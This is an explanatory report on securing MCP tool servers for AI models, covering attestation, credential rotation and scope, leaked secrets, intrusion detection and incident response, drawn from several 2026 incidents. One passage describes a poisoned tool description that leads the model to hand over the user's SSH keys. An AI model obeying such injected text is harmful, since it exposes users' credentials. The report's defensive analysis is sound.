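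The client has to get the expected measurement from a trustworthy source. For open-source code, an outsider could rebuild the image and compute the measurement. The attestation report should also include the key that protects the client's connection. Otherwise, an impostor could pass the client's random number to the genuine server and return that server's report as its own.

There is little sign that anyone uses remote attestation with MCP. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, includes it among the controls in its MCP security paper. The only public implementation seems to be *Attestable MCP*, an open-source server listed in the Agentpedia directory. The directory suggests it for clients that need "absolute assurance" of a server's trustworthiness, but attestation cannot provide that.

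### The impostor and the break-in

| Check | Impostor's server | Approved server after a break-in |
|---|---|---|
| TLS certificate | Fails if the impostor uses the genuine address, passes for a lookalike address | Passes |
| Attested Tool-Server Admission | Fails, if the genuine document lists its hosts | Passes, but the model can call only listed tools |
| Capability certificate | Fails without a certificate in strict mode, but an impostor might obtain one for their own domain | Passes until someone revokes the certificate |
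| Hardware attestation | Fails if the code differs from the expected code | Usually passes if the attacker exploited the running program |

An impostor lacks something the genuine server has, such as its domain, its private key or a signature from someone the client trusts, but an attacker inside the genuine server can use all of them. When the attacker broke into Mittwald's server, customers' assistants were still connecting to the right company. A signed document would also have remained valid, because it contains a version number but no digest of the code.

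Attestation has the same weakness for a different reason. It measures the program at launch, including any flaw, and the measurement does not change when an attacker later exploits that flaw. Attestation works better against an attacker who replaces the image and restarts the server, or who controls the hosting platform and tries to read the server's memory from outside.

A client can sometimes notice a break-in if the attacker changes the tools. In an example from *MCP-38*, an attacker rewrites the description of an approved file-reading tool so that the model hands over the user's SSH keys. A client that had stored a hash of the approved description could block the tool and ask the user. Metere's tool list would miss this change because it compares only names. The rewritten description could also attract calls meant for another server, as the last row of the misbinding results suggests.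 But honest developers also change descriptions, so users would see many warnings about harmless changes. The hash check would also miss an attacker who only copies the keys passing through the server, since that doesn't require changing any tool.

Fast revocation helps only after someone has discovered the break-in, and Mittwald took eight days to discover it. Switching the server off then protected every client faster than a four-hour revocation would have. Revocation would matter more if the attacker had copied the server's private key, because the key would still work on another machine even with the server off.

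## How much does replacing secrets limit a breach?

Secrets that an attacker has copied from a compromised MCP server still work after the server is switched off. Replacing them can cut the time they stay usable from years to minutes, but this does much less against an attacker who needs only a few minutes.

Scheduled rotation replaces a secret at fixed intervals, whether or not anyone suspects a theft. Emergency rotation replaces it as soon as someone suspects one. In both cases, issuing the new secret and revoking the old one are separate steps. If an administrator installs a new key but forgets to revoke the old one, a thief who has the old key can still use it. Some credentials, such as an OAuth access token that lasts an hour, expire without anyone having to revoke them.

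### How long a stolen key works

Suppose the company replaces the file-search server's key every T days and revokes the old key at the same moment. A thief who copies the key can use it only until the next replacement, which is at most T days away. If the theft is equally likely at any moment, the thief has T/2 days on average, which is 45 days for a 90-day key and 30 minutes for a one-hour token.

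Under the same assumption, if an attack's length in days, a, is less than T, the chance that the thief has enough time is 1 − a/T. The table uses a six-minute attack, like the one on TanStack, and one that needs the same key for a week.

| Lifetime of the credential | Average time left | Longest time left | Chance of at least six minutes | Chance of at least a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 45 days | 90 days | Over 99.9% | 92% |
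| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | Over 99.9% | 77% |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 24 hours | 99.6% | 0% |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 90% | 0% |

Replacing a 90-day key with a one-hour token makes the average time left after a theft 2,160 times shorter, but the six-minute attack still succeeds nine times out of ten. The defender's odds may be worse in practice, because thefts don't happen at random moments. Malware that runs when a build or a server starts will often find a newly issued token with nearly the full hour left. BoostSecurity's *AquaSecurity's Trivy Supply Chain Compromise Incident Response Guide* (2026) argues that a short-lived token's narrow window "significantly limits the damage". That is true if the thief explores slowly or sells the token, but not if a script carries out a prepared attack as soon as it has the token.

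Scheduled rotation is most useful against attackers who store stolen credentials for later use. The TeamPCP attackers collected most of their credential archive between 19 and 24 March 2026, and researchers obtained the archive in August. A key with a 90-day lifetime stolen on 24 March would have stopped working by 22 June, even if its owner never learned of the theft.

### When the assumptions fail

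The calculation assumes that the service rejects the old key as soon as the new one takes effect, and that the thief can't read the new one.

Many services keep the old key working for a while after issuing a new one, so that programs can switch without an outage. With a seven-day overlap, a stolen 90-day key works for 52 days on average and 97 at most, instead of 45 and 90. If nobody revokes the old key, it works until it expires, regardless of the rotation schedule. A stolen token with Fly.io's default lifetime of 20 years would then work for ten years on average.

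Companies can believe they have revoked a key when they haven't. *The Credentials Were Rotated. They Still Worked* (Cardiet, 2026) describes an organization in the TeamPCP archive that told the security researcher Kevin Beaumont it had rotated everything. Its disclosure policy allowed outsiders to test credentials, so Beaumont tried the old ones, and they worked. Cardiet stresses that this is one unnamed organization, so the case doesn't show how often this happens. A company can check a rotation the same way, by trying the old credential and seeing whether the service refuses it.

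The second assumption fails while the attacker is still inside the server, because the attacker can read each new key as soon as the server can. Someone who stayed for eight days, as at Mittwald, could have collected 192 one-hour tokens. Short lifetimes start to help once the attacker is out, because the last stolen token expires within an hour. A stolen 90-day key would work for another 45 days on average unless somebody revoked it.

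### An emergency rotation, in order

Suppose the company discovers that someone has been running code inside its hosted file-search server.

1. **Remove the attacker's access.** The company disconnects the server and keeps a copy of its disk and logs for the investigation. It can revoke old secrets immediately, but it shouldn't put new ones on any machine the attacker may still control. The replacements have to wait for a clean server without the flaw, which could take days if nobody knows how the attacker got in.

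2. **List every secret the server could read or receive.** The obvious ones are in its settings. Astrix Security found that MCP servers took 79% of API keys from environment variables, which any code running inside the server can normally read. The list also needs saved files, deployment tokens and whatever the cloud provider's metadata service would return. The secrets a server receives are easier to forget. As at Smithery, only customers can revoke the keys they have sent, so a host has to warn them.

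3. **Revoke and reissue.** The company starts with credentials that can read or create other credentials. In a scheduled rotation, an administrator usually installs the new key before revoking the old one, to avoid an outage. In an emergency it is safer to revoke first and accept the outage. Someone then tests that each service refuses the old value.

4. **End sessions.** Changing a password doesn't necessarily end the sessions already open, so the company has to end them separately. It also has to revoke OAuth refresh tokens, which a program exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire.

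5. **Look for keys the attacker added.** An attacker with enough access can create an API key, add an SSH user or approve an OAuth application. These were never on the list of stolen secrets, so they survive the first four steps. Mittwald's customers had to look for them after the company revoked all its session tokens.

6. **Check how the secrets were used.** The exposure period runs from the earliest possible theft to the moment each service began refusing the old secret. For the TeamPCP attacks, Cardiet recommends searching from 27 February to late March. If the logs show that someone downloaded a database, rotation can't undo that. Clean logs are also weak evidence that nobody copied a secret, since copying a key from a server leaves no trace at the service that accepts it.

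The second step takes longest if the company has no list of its secrets. Cardiet passes on advice from the security firm Flare to treat rotation as an inventory exercise, because rotation works only if the company knows the full set of secrets. A list written before the break-in therefore helps a good deal.

### Why piecemeal rotation fails

Suppose the file-search server has three secrets: a key to the file service, a key to an email service, and a cloud key that can read the company's secret store. An administrator replaces the file key on Monday, the email key on Tuesday and the cloud key on Wednesday. On Tuesday evening the attacker uses the old cloud key to read the two replacements. By Wednesday night none of the old secrets work, but the attacker has the new file and email keys. Revoking the cloud key first would have prevented this.

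Something similar may have happened at Trivy, whose maintainers replaced credentials after the theft in late February but were attacked again on 19 March. Their GitHub advisory, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), explains that the rotation was not "atomic", meaning they didn't revoke all the credentials at once. The rotation took a few days, and the attacker could have used a still-valid token to read the new secrets. Aqua Security, which owns Trivy, says the rotation missed some credentials and the attacker kept using them. Aqua seems to accept the first explanation too, since Trend Micro quotes it as saying that attackers "may have been privy to refreshed tokens".

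The outside evidence is mixed. *20 Days Later* (Proulx, 2026) first reported that Aqua had never replaced the main token of aqua-bot, the account that automated Trivy's releases, but then withdrew the claim. Six scheduled runs of one workflow had failed in a row from 28 February, and runs began succeeding again on the evening of 1 March. This pattern would be expected if the old token stopped working before the workflow had the new one. Proulx therefore left open how the attacker got back in.

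CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* (2026) reports that activity continued through a different user and token after 1 March, and that the same token reappeared in the attack on 19 March. It estimates that a token stayed usable for about 20 days after the rotation. The two dates are 18 days apart, so CloudSEK probably counted from the original theft on 27 February.

Both primary accounts agree that the incomplete rotation left the attackers a way in, and Microsoft (2026) traces the attack to an earlier incident that had not been fully cleaned up. It is much less certain whether the attackers used a credential that Aqua had missed or one they had stolen during the rotation. Aqua hasn't published how many credentials it missed or what kind they were, as Robert complains.

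The same thing then happened on a smaller scale. Aqua believed it had contained the attack on the evening of 19 March, but on 22 March the attackers used separately stolen credentials to upload two malicious Trivy images to Docker Hub. On 20 March, Proulx had listed Docker Hub credentials among the secrets that the malicious release build could read, which may or may not be the ones the attackers used. Proulx also pointed out that the same build had written a package-signing key to disk unencrypted, and that Aqua had not replaced this key, which had been in use since 2019.

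A partial rotation does harm when people treat it as complete, because they then stop looking for the intruder. Robert concludes that a botched rotation is worse than none, because it gave Trivy's users 18 days of false assurance. That goes too far, since with no rotation the attackers would have kept every credential.

### What scope adds

A key's lifetime limits how long a thief can use it, and its scope limits what the thief can do with it. Suppose the company's account at the file service holds 40 projects with 500 files each, and a thief can copy ten files a second.

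| | Read-only key for one project | Account-wide key |
|---|---|---|
| Files the thief can copy | 500 | 20,000 |
| Time to copy them all | 50 seconds | About 33 minutes |
| Changing or deleting files | Impossible | Possible |
| Creating more keys or users | Impossible | Possible |
| Effect of revoking the key | Ends the thief's access | Ends it only if the thief hasn't created another key |

A short lifetime barely protects the single project, since almost any stolen token will last the 50 seconds needed to copy it. But the narrow key never exposes more than that project. An account-wide token that expires after an hour gives the thief 30 minutes on average, enough to copy 18,000 files. In this example, the narrow key exposes far less than the broad token, even if it lasts 90 days. Credentials should be both narrow and short-lived, but if a company can fix only one this week, scope is probably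 the better choice.

Broad credentials are also harder to replace. Proulx found that at least 33 workflows across Aqua's repositories used the aqua-bot token, so an attacker could steal it from any of them, and rotating it could break them. The Eclipse Foundation's *Don't become the next Trivy* ranks the alternatives on GitHub, starting with the temporary token that GitHub gives each workflow run. The short-lived tokens of a GitHub App, a separate identity for automation with its own permissions, are second, and personal tokens with narrow permissions and an expiry date are third. The guidance advises against "classic" personal tokens unless a service accepts nothing else.

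The scope of a key to a paid AI service can include a spending limit. Business Standard reports that Unit 42 found companies that had lost millions of dollars to thieves who resold access to the companies' AI accounts. A low spending limit would have reduced those losses even if the keys had never expired.

### Vaults, brokers and per-user logins

A secret vault stores secrets in encrypted form and gives them to programs that prove their identity. With a vault, the file-search server doesn't need a key in its configuration file, and an administrator can replace the key in one place. However, an attacker running code inside the server can still read the key when the server uses it, or request from the vault any other secret the server is allowed to fetch. The vault also becomes a target, because it holds the keys of every server in the company.

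Servers can fetch a key from the vault once, at start-up, or each time they need it. Fetching it each time is better, because a server that reads its key only at start-up will fail after a rotation until someone restarts it, which gives administrators a reason to put rotation off. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) also recommends fetching the key each time, but on the grounds that nobody can meaningfully revoke a token held in a program's memory. That reason is wrong, since a service can refuse a revoked token wherever the copies are.

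A credential broker goes further by never giving the server the key. The file-search server sends its request to the broker, which adds the key, calls the file service and passes back the documents. An intruder in the server can misuse the connection while the break-in lasts but can't steal the key, so disconnecting the server ends the intruder's access. The broker needs limits on what each server may request, or it will forward a request to delete every file. It also holds many valuable keys in one program, much as LiteLLM does.

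Dhamsania also describes Microsoft's recommendation to put a gateway in front of MCP servers. The gateway rejects any caller without a valid token meant for the server it is calling. Unlike a broker, it doesn't hide the server's own keys from someone who has already got in.

With per-user OAuth, the server uses a separate token for each employee instead of one shared key. A stolen token exposes only what that employee may read, and the company can revoke it without interrupting anyone else. But if the server stores everyone's tokens, an intruder who reads the store gets them all, as the Salesloft attack showed. The store may include refresh tokens, which often last for months, so a thief who can use one isn't limited to the 30 minutes in the first table. Some services accept a refresh token only together with the application's own secret, but this helps little if the server stores both.

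For a server with a few users, a vault and a key with narrow permissions may be enough. Per-user OAuth is worth the extra work where employees have very different access rights, because a single shared key has to cover everything that any of them may read.

### How many leaked MCP credentials still work?

In its report on 2025, GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub pages, and 2,117 of them (8.8%) were valid. It partly blames popular set-up guides, which tell users to paste keys directly into those files.

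The true share of working secrets could well be higher, because researchers can usually test a key only if they recognise which service issued it. Hush Security studied about 82,000 MCP configuration files and found that 55% of the hardcoded secrets had no recognisable format. According to Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files* (2026), many of these appeared to be tokens for companies' internal MCP servers.

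Hush found a secret written directly into 12% of the places where a file could hold a credential. Of the credentials whose scope it could classify, 53% gave access to a whole organization, account, workspace or database. Of the credentials whose type had a known expiry policy, 80% didn't expire by default. Of all the hardcoded secrets, 24% were of types that had broad access and didn't expire by default. Hush didn't test whether any of the secrets still worked, so these figures only indicate how much harm a working one could do.

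Deleting a secret from a file doesn't revoke it, and Git keeps the old versions. Hush checked up to seven earlier versions of each of 7,681 files that contained credentials, and in 243 files (3%) found a secret that someone had removed from the current version.

There seem to be no figures yet for how long leaked MCP credentials stay valid, but GitGuardian has tracked leaked secrets in general. Of those it confirmed as valid in 2022, 64% still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) gives 66% for secrets from 2023, 70% for 2024 and 77% for 2025. The small differences between years suggest that owners who revoke a leaked secret mostly do so within the first year, and that the rest rarely revoke theirs later. These percentages can't be compared directly with the 8.8%, because they leave out secrets that had already stopped working when GitGuardian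 first tested them.

GitGuardian, which sells tools for managing secrets, blames the fear of outages. This is plausible, given that replacing one token at Aqua seems to have broken a scheduled job for about a day and a half. Forgotten copies make such failures more likely. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) analysed data that the second Shai-Hulud worm had stolen from 6,943 machines, and found each working secret in about eight places on the same machine. An administrator who updates only one copy may break whatever uses the others. Rotating keys on a schedule is therefore worthwhile even where the calculated benefit is small, because it reveals forgotten copies at a planned time instead of during a break-in.

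## What can intrusion detection catch, and how soon?

A company can begin an emergency rotation only after somebody notices the break-in. Mittwald took eight days to notice its attacker, whereas an outside researcher spotted the malicious TanStack packages within 20 minutes. Much of the difference comes from access, because anyone can download and inspect a new npm release, and several security companies do this all day, but usually only the operator can see what happens inside a running server.

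### Watching the server

To open a file, start another program or connect to the network, a program has to make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Ordinary containers on one machine share its kernel, so a single monitor can watch all of them. Falco, an open-source monitor, collects system calls from the kernel, notes which container each one came from and compares them with a list of rules. One rule might raise an alarm whenever a shell starts in the file-search container.

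That rule would work well because the file-search server is predictable. It runs one program, reads its own settings and connects to the file service, and it never needs a shell. If an attacker exploits a command injection flaw to start one, it is obviously out of place.

A server whose tool runs arbitrary code is much harder to profile. Its users ask it to start shells, install packages and contact unfamiliar websites, so an attacker's commands look like theirs. The operator can run such a tool in a sandbox without credentials and watch for things no user's code should do there, such as contacting the cloud provider's metadata service.

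Some attacks don't change system calls in a way that would reveal them. The rogue postmark-mcp package sent each email through Postmark as usual, but with one extra recipient. Falco would have recorded the same program connecting to the same service. To detect the extra recipient, a user would have had to compare Postmark's records with the recipients they had asked for.

The operator can also monitor **outgoing connections** by listing the few addresses the file-search server needs and raising an alarm, or blocking the connection, when it tries any other. A list of known bad addresses is much weaker. The TanStack malware sent stolen data through the network of Session, a messaging service. *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes this as a deliberate attempt to use a domain that companies are unlikely to block.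 A file-search server has no reason to contact a messaging service, so a list of permitted addresses would have stopped this. But the malware could also upload the data to GitHub, which most build machines need to reach.

**Credential logs** cover what happens away from the server. A cloud provider or file service can record each request's key, network address and action. At Smithery, an alarm could have gone off when GitGuardian's researchers took a token meant for uploading images and used it to list apps and run a command. Requests from an unfamiliar network are also suspicious, but an attacker working through the compromised server will have the usual address.

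Speed is a poor sign of intrusion on an MCP server. Mittwald's managing director pointed out that the attacker's steps were only seconds apart, but so are calls from AI assistants, the server's ordinary users. One network address presenting many customers' session tokens would be a stronger sign. Martin quotes Mittwald as saying that the attacker disguised the access attempts and created diversions, so the attacker may have anticipated such checks.

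**Decoy credentials** are keys that no legitimate program uses. The company might leave a fake cloud key among the file-search server's settings and ask the provider to report any attempt to use it. False alarms are rare, though an employee or security scanner occasionally finds the key and tries it. Decoys are well suited to catching attackers like TeamPCP, whose malware collected every secret it could find. But the alarm comes only when the thief tries the key, which may be months after the theft, and an attacker who only misuses the server's existing connection won't trigger it.

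A customer of a hosted server can also use a decoy, by storing a document with a fake password where the server can read it. This is one of the few monitors that work without the host's cooperation.

### A test on a build machine

Build machines are easier to monitor than many servers because they repeat much the same steps every time. *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) describes a trial of Harden-Runner, a monitor for GitHub Actions from the security company StepSecurity. The TanStack worm had infected a library for the search engine OpenSearch, and the company installed that library on a monitored build machine.

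Harden-Runner recorded four outgoing connections during the installation. Two went to the npm registry, as expected. The malware made the other two, one to a domain the attackers controlled and one to GitHub's API. The monitor also recorded that the installer had started a shell, which had started an unfamiliar JavaScript program. That program requested a GitHub token and launched a second program to read the build's secrets from memory.

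Builds contact GitHub all the time, so the destination of the fourth connection would have looked normal. Only the program making the connection was odd, which is why the process record matters here.

This was a vendor's demonstration on one package already known to be malicious. It didn't measure the rate of false alarms or missed attacks, which would require many ordinary builds and a range of infected packages that the monitor's makers hadn't seen. It also didn't involve an MCP server, although Kurmi lists cmux-agent-mcp, nextmove-mcp and @squawk/mcp among the packages the worm infected. An MCP server acts on a model's requests, so its behaviour probably varies more than a build's, and a monitor tuned on builds could raise more false alarms there.

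### Watching releases

The infected TanStack packages were conspicuous. Kurmi compared clean and infected versions of one package and found that the compressed file had grown from 190 KB to 905 KB. The infected version contained 23 more files, including one that the package's list of contents should have kept out. StepSecurity's automated scanner flagged the attack, and TanStack credited the company with the discovery.

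Scanners sometimes miss malware. The dforge-mcp loader ran only when the server started, so a scanner that just installed the package and watched its behavior would have missed it. Aikido's *A Shai-Hulud npm payload came back 111 days later* reports that a known worm reappeared on npm and passed the malware scanning there.

Projects can also monitor their own build platform. Both TanStack workflow runs that published malware ended in failure. SLSA suggests an alarm for any package published by a failed run, which it says would have detected the attack within minutes and could have cut the exposure by hours. Detection within minutes is a reasonable claim, but saving hours is hard to reconcile with TanStack's postmortem. The outside researcher detected the attack in less than 20 minutes, so an internal alarm could have saved at most that much detection time. According to devtake, the malicious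 files stayed available for hours because npm doesn't let maintainers remove a version that other packages depend on. TanStack acknowledged in the postmortem that it had no internal alarms.

At dforge-mcp, the change to the release trigger gave 14 minutes' warning before the workflow could publish unattended. Infosecurity Magazine reports that CloudSEK recommends an alarm for this kind of change. Workflow triggers rarely change, so there would be few false alarms. But somebody would have had to react within minutes, and an alert sent only to the maintainer's GitHub account would have gone to an account the attacker was using.

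A monitor can also search Sigstore's public signing log for new entries that carry a project's identity and notify the project's developers. The log still contains the entry for the malicious dforge-mcp release, which identifies the attacker's commit. The entry listed the correct repository and workflow, so a monitor couldn't have identified it as malicious. A developer would have had to realise that nobody had planned a release. A project that publishes twice a month would get only 24 of these notifications a year. The monitor misses any unsigned release that an attacker uploads with a stolen token.

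### MemTensor: releases without a commit

On 23 September 2026, attackers published malicious versions of two packages from MemTensor, which makes a memory system for AI agents. Its npm package connects the agent program OpenClaw to a memory service. The package isn't an MCP server, but like one, it handles users' prompts and may run alongside valuable credentials.

The malicious npm releases came from an account that had also published genuine ones, but the malicious releases lacked `gitHead`, a field that normally names the source commit. SC Media reports that the security company Socket took the missing field as evidence that the releases hadn't come through the project's usual build workflow.

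The missing field is easy to detect and a useful warning, but it doesn't prove an attack, because a developer who publishes by hand from a folder outside Git also leaves it out. An attacker who knows about the check can fill in the field, since it isn't a signed record like provenance. A monitor should therefore look for a change from the project's earlier releases, but a normal-looking field doesn't show that a release is safe.

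Socket suspected a stolen account. SafeDep found that the attacker had pushed commits that made MemTensor's release workflows leak their publishing tokens, as summarised in The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026). Both explanations can be true if the attacker used the stolen npm token outside the workflow. In that case, the first warning was the commits in the repository, which came before any malicious release.

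*New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain* (Zanki, 2026) reports that workflows designed to steal secrets also ran in LiteLLM's repository 11 days before the October attack. Socket published the report on 23 October, two days after the malicious release. An alarm for new or changed workflows could have given LiteLLM more than a week to respond.

MemTensor's users also had a chance to notice the compromise. The infected plugin started a separate program whenever OpenClaw's gateway started and each time the agent recalled a memory. It also passed the user's prompt to that program. On a machine where the plugin had never started other programs, this would have been a clear anomaly for a process monitor to report.

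### Who noticed, and when

The fastest detection among these cases involved Tensorlake, which provides isolated environments for AI agents. Researchers found a malicious version of its npm package about 11 minutes after it was published, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026).

| Incident | Signal available | Who noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
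| Mittwald, October 2026 | A new account exploited the server a few minutes after registration | Mittwald | 8 days after the break-in, 14 after the first test |
| TanStack, May 2026 | Packages appeared from failed workflow runs | An outside researcher | Within 20 minutes |
| dforge-mcp, September 2026 | The release trigger changed | CloudSEK reported it publicly | 11 days until the report |
| MemTensor, September 2026 | Releases lacked `gitHead` | Outside security companies | The same day |
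| Tensorlake, October 2026 | Disguised code ran at installation | Outside researchers | About 11 minutes |

The delays don't all measure the same thing. CloudSEK's 11 days for dforge-mcp run until a report was published, but someone may have noticed the attack earlier, since the malicious version stopped being the latest after 36 minutes. SC Media dates the MemTensor releases to early on 23 September, and *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026) reported them at 09:16 UTC that day, so the delay was probably a matter of hours.

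Mittwald's eight days don't seem unusual for an intrusion into a company's private systems. An attacker entered a development environment at Chainstack, a provider of blockchain infrastructure, on 26 October and reached production on 29 October. The Block's *Chainstack says AI-powered security breach exposed customer data; threat now contained* (2026) reports that the company detected the intrusion and cut it off on 31 October, five days after it began. Two cases are too few to establish a typical delay, but in both the attacker had days to copy secrets.

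Public packages get faster attention than hosted servers, and popularity doesn't fully explain it, since Tensorlake's package has only about 12,000 downloads a week. An MCP server on npm benefits from outside scanners even if its author monitors nothing. Nobody provides the same free service for a company's hosted server.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

More alarms might not have helped Mittwald. Suppose, for illustration, that a host runs 3,000 MCP servers and its monitor raises one false alarm per server every 100 days. The host would get 30 false alarms a day, or 10,950 for each real intrusion if there is one intrusion a year. At ten minutes each, checking the false alarms would take five hours a day.

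The host could add a second monitor with the same false-alarm rate and investigate only when both go off for the same server on the same day. If their false alarms are independent, the chance that both give one for a particular server on a particular day is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that each monitor catches 90% of intrusions, again independently and on the same day.

| When the host investigates | False alarms a day | False alarms a year | Intrusions caught |
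|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor goes off | 30 | 10,950 | 90% |
| Either monitor goes off | About 60 | About 21,800 | 99% |
| Both go off on the same day | 0.3 | About 110 | 81% |

Requiring both signals cuts false alarms by 99% but raises the share of intrusions missed on the host from 10% to 19%. The missed intrusions may also be those that cause little unusual activity. For example, an attacker who only records passing API keys might send them out over a permitted connection and never start a new process.

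The independence assumption is also optimistic, because a software update can start an unfamiliar program and contact a new address at the same time. If one in ten of the first monitor's false alarms comes from an update that also sets off the second, the host gets at least three double alarms a day, or 1,095 a year. The host can reduce this number by grouping alarms from servers that have just received the same image, but alarms from a malicious update would be grouped too.

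A better approach is to give the signals different weights. Use of a decoy key or a shell running in the file-search container deserves an immediate response, but an unfamiliar outgoing connection from a server that runs users' code can wait for a second signal.

False alarms also lead people to expect more of them. In December 2025 the hosting company Hostinger flagged a file on a server belonging to StudioCMS, a website software project, probably the day after a break-in. The team assumed that its own testing had set off the warning, and the attacker stayed. StudioCMS now thinks that Hostinger was right.

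### After the alarm

The first step is to isolate the server by blocking both incoming requests and outgoing traffic, because malware already inside could otherwise keep sending out what it has collected. The block should be set outside the server, for instance in the cloud provider's network settings, since an intruder with root access could undo a rule inside it.

The host can automate this step with little downtime, even with many false alarms. In the example above, isolating a server for half an hour after every false alarm would take up 15 of the 72,000 server-hours in a day, and each customer would lose half an hour every 100 days on average. That may be acceptable for a file search server, but probably not for one that handles payments.

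Isolation has to cover every place where the stolen credentials work. Mittwald switched off the MCP server but disabled mStudio logins and SSH only the next day, at about 11:34 according to CERT.at. Unless Mittwald had already revoked the stolen session tokens, the attacker could still have used them overnight.

Next, the company should **preserve evidence** before shutting the server down. The remote shell in the dforge-mcp attack deleted itself from disk as it ran, so a copy of the disk alone could have missed it. Investigators also need a copy of the server's memory, and logs stored where the intruder couldn't edit them. Good logs also let outsiders check the company's conclusions. After the TanStack attack, Grafana Labs gave the security company Mandiant access to its log system for an independent audit.

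OPSShield makes security software for web hosts. In November 2026, an attacker sent a malicious update to about 2,950 of its customers' servers. OPSShield's logs hadn't recorded the request that let the attacker in, so the company patched two possible entry points without knowing which one the attacker had used, according to Help Net Security's *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* (2026). The attacker had also copied three of OPSShield's cloud servers, and the company had to find and delete the copies.

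Mishcon de Reya warns that the Tensorlake malware monitored stolen GitHub tokens and could, in some circumstances, wipe the victim's home directory when someone revoked one. The company should therefore preserve the disk and stop the malware before revoking the token, as long as this takes minutes rather than days.

Finally, the company should **rebuild** the server from an image whose digest and signature it has checked, rather than try to clean the old one. The Hacker News reported that the TanStack malware added itself to the coding tools Claude Code and VS Code to run each time they started. Uninstalling the infected package would have left those copies behind.

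A genuine image can still contain the malicious dependency or the flaw that let the attacker in, so the company may need a fix or a digest from before the attack. OPSShield is rebuilding its servers from clean images with tighter settings and full request logging. If the attacker returns through an entry point OPSShield missed, it should at least be able to see which one.
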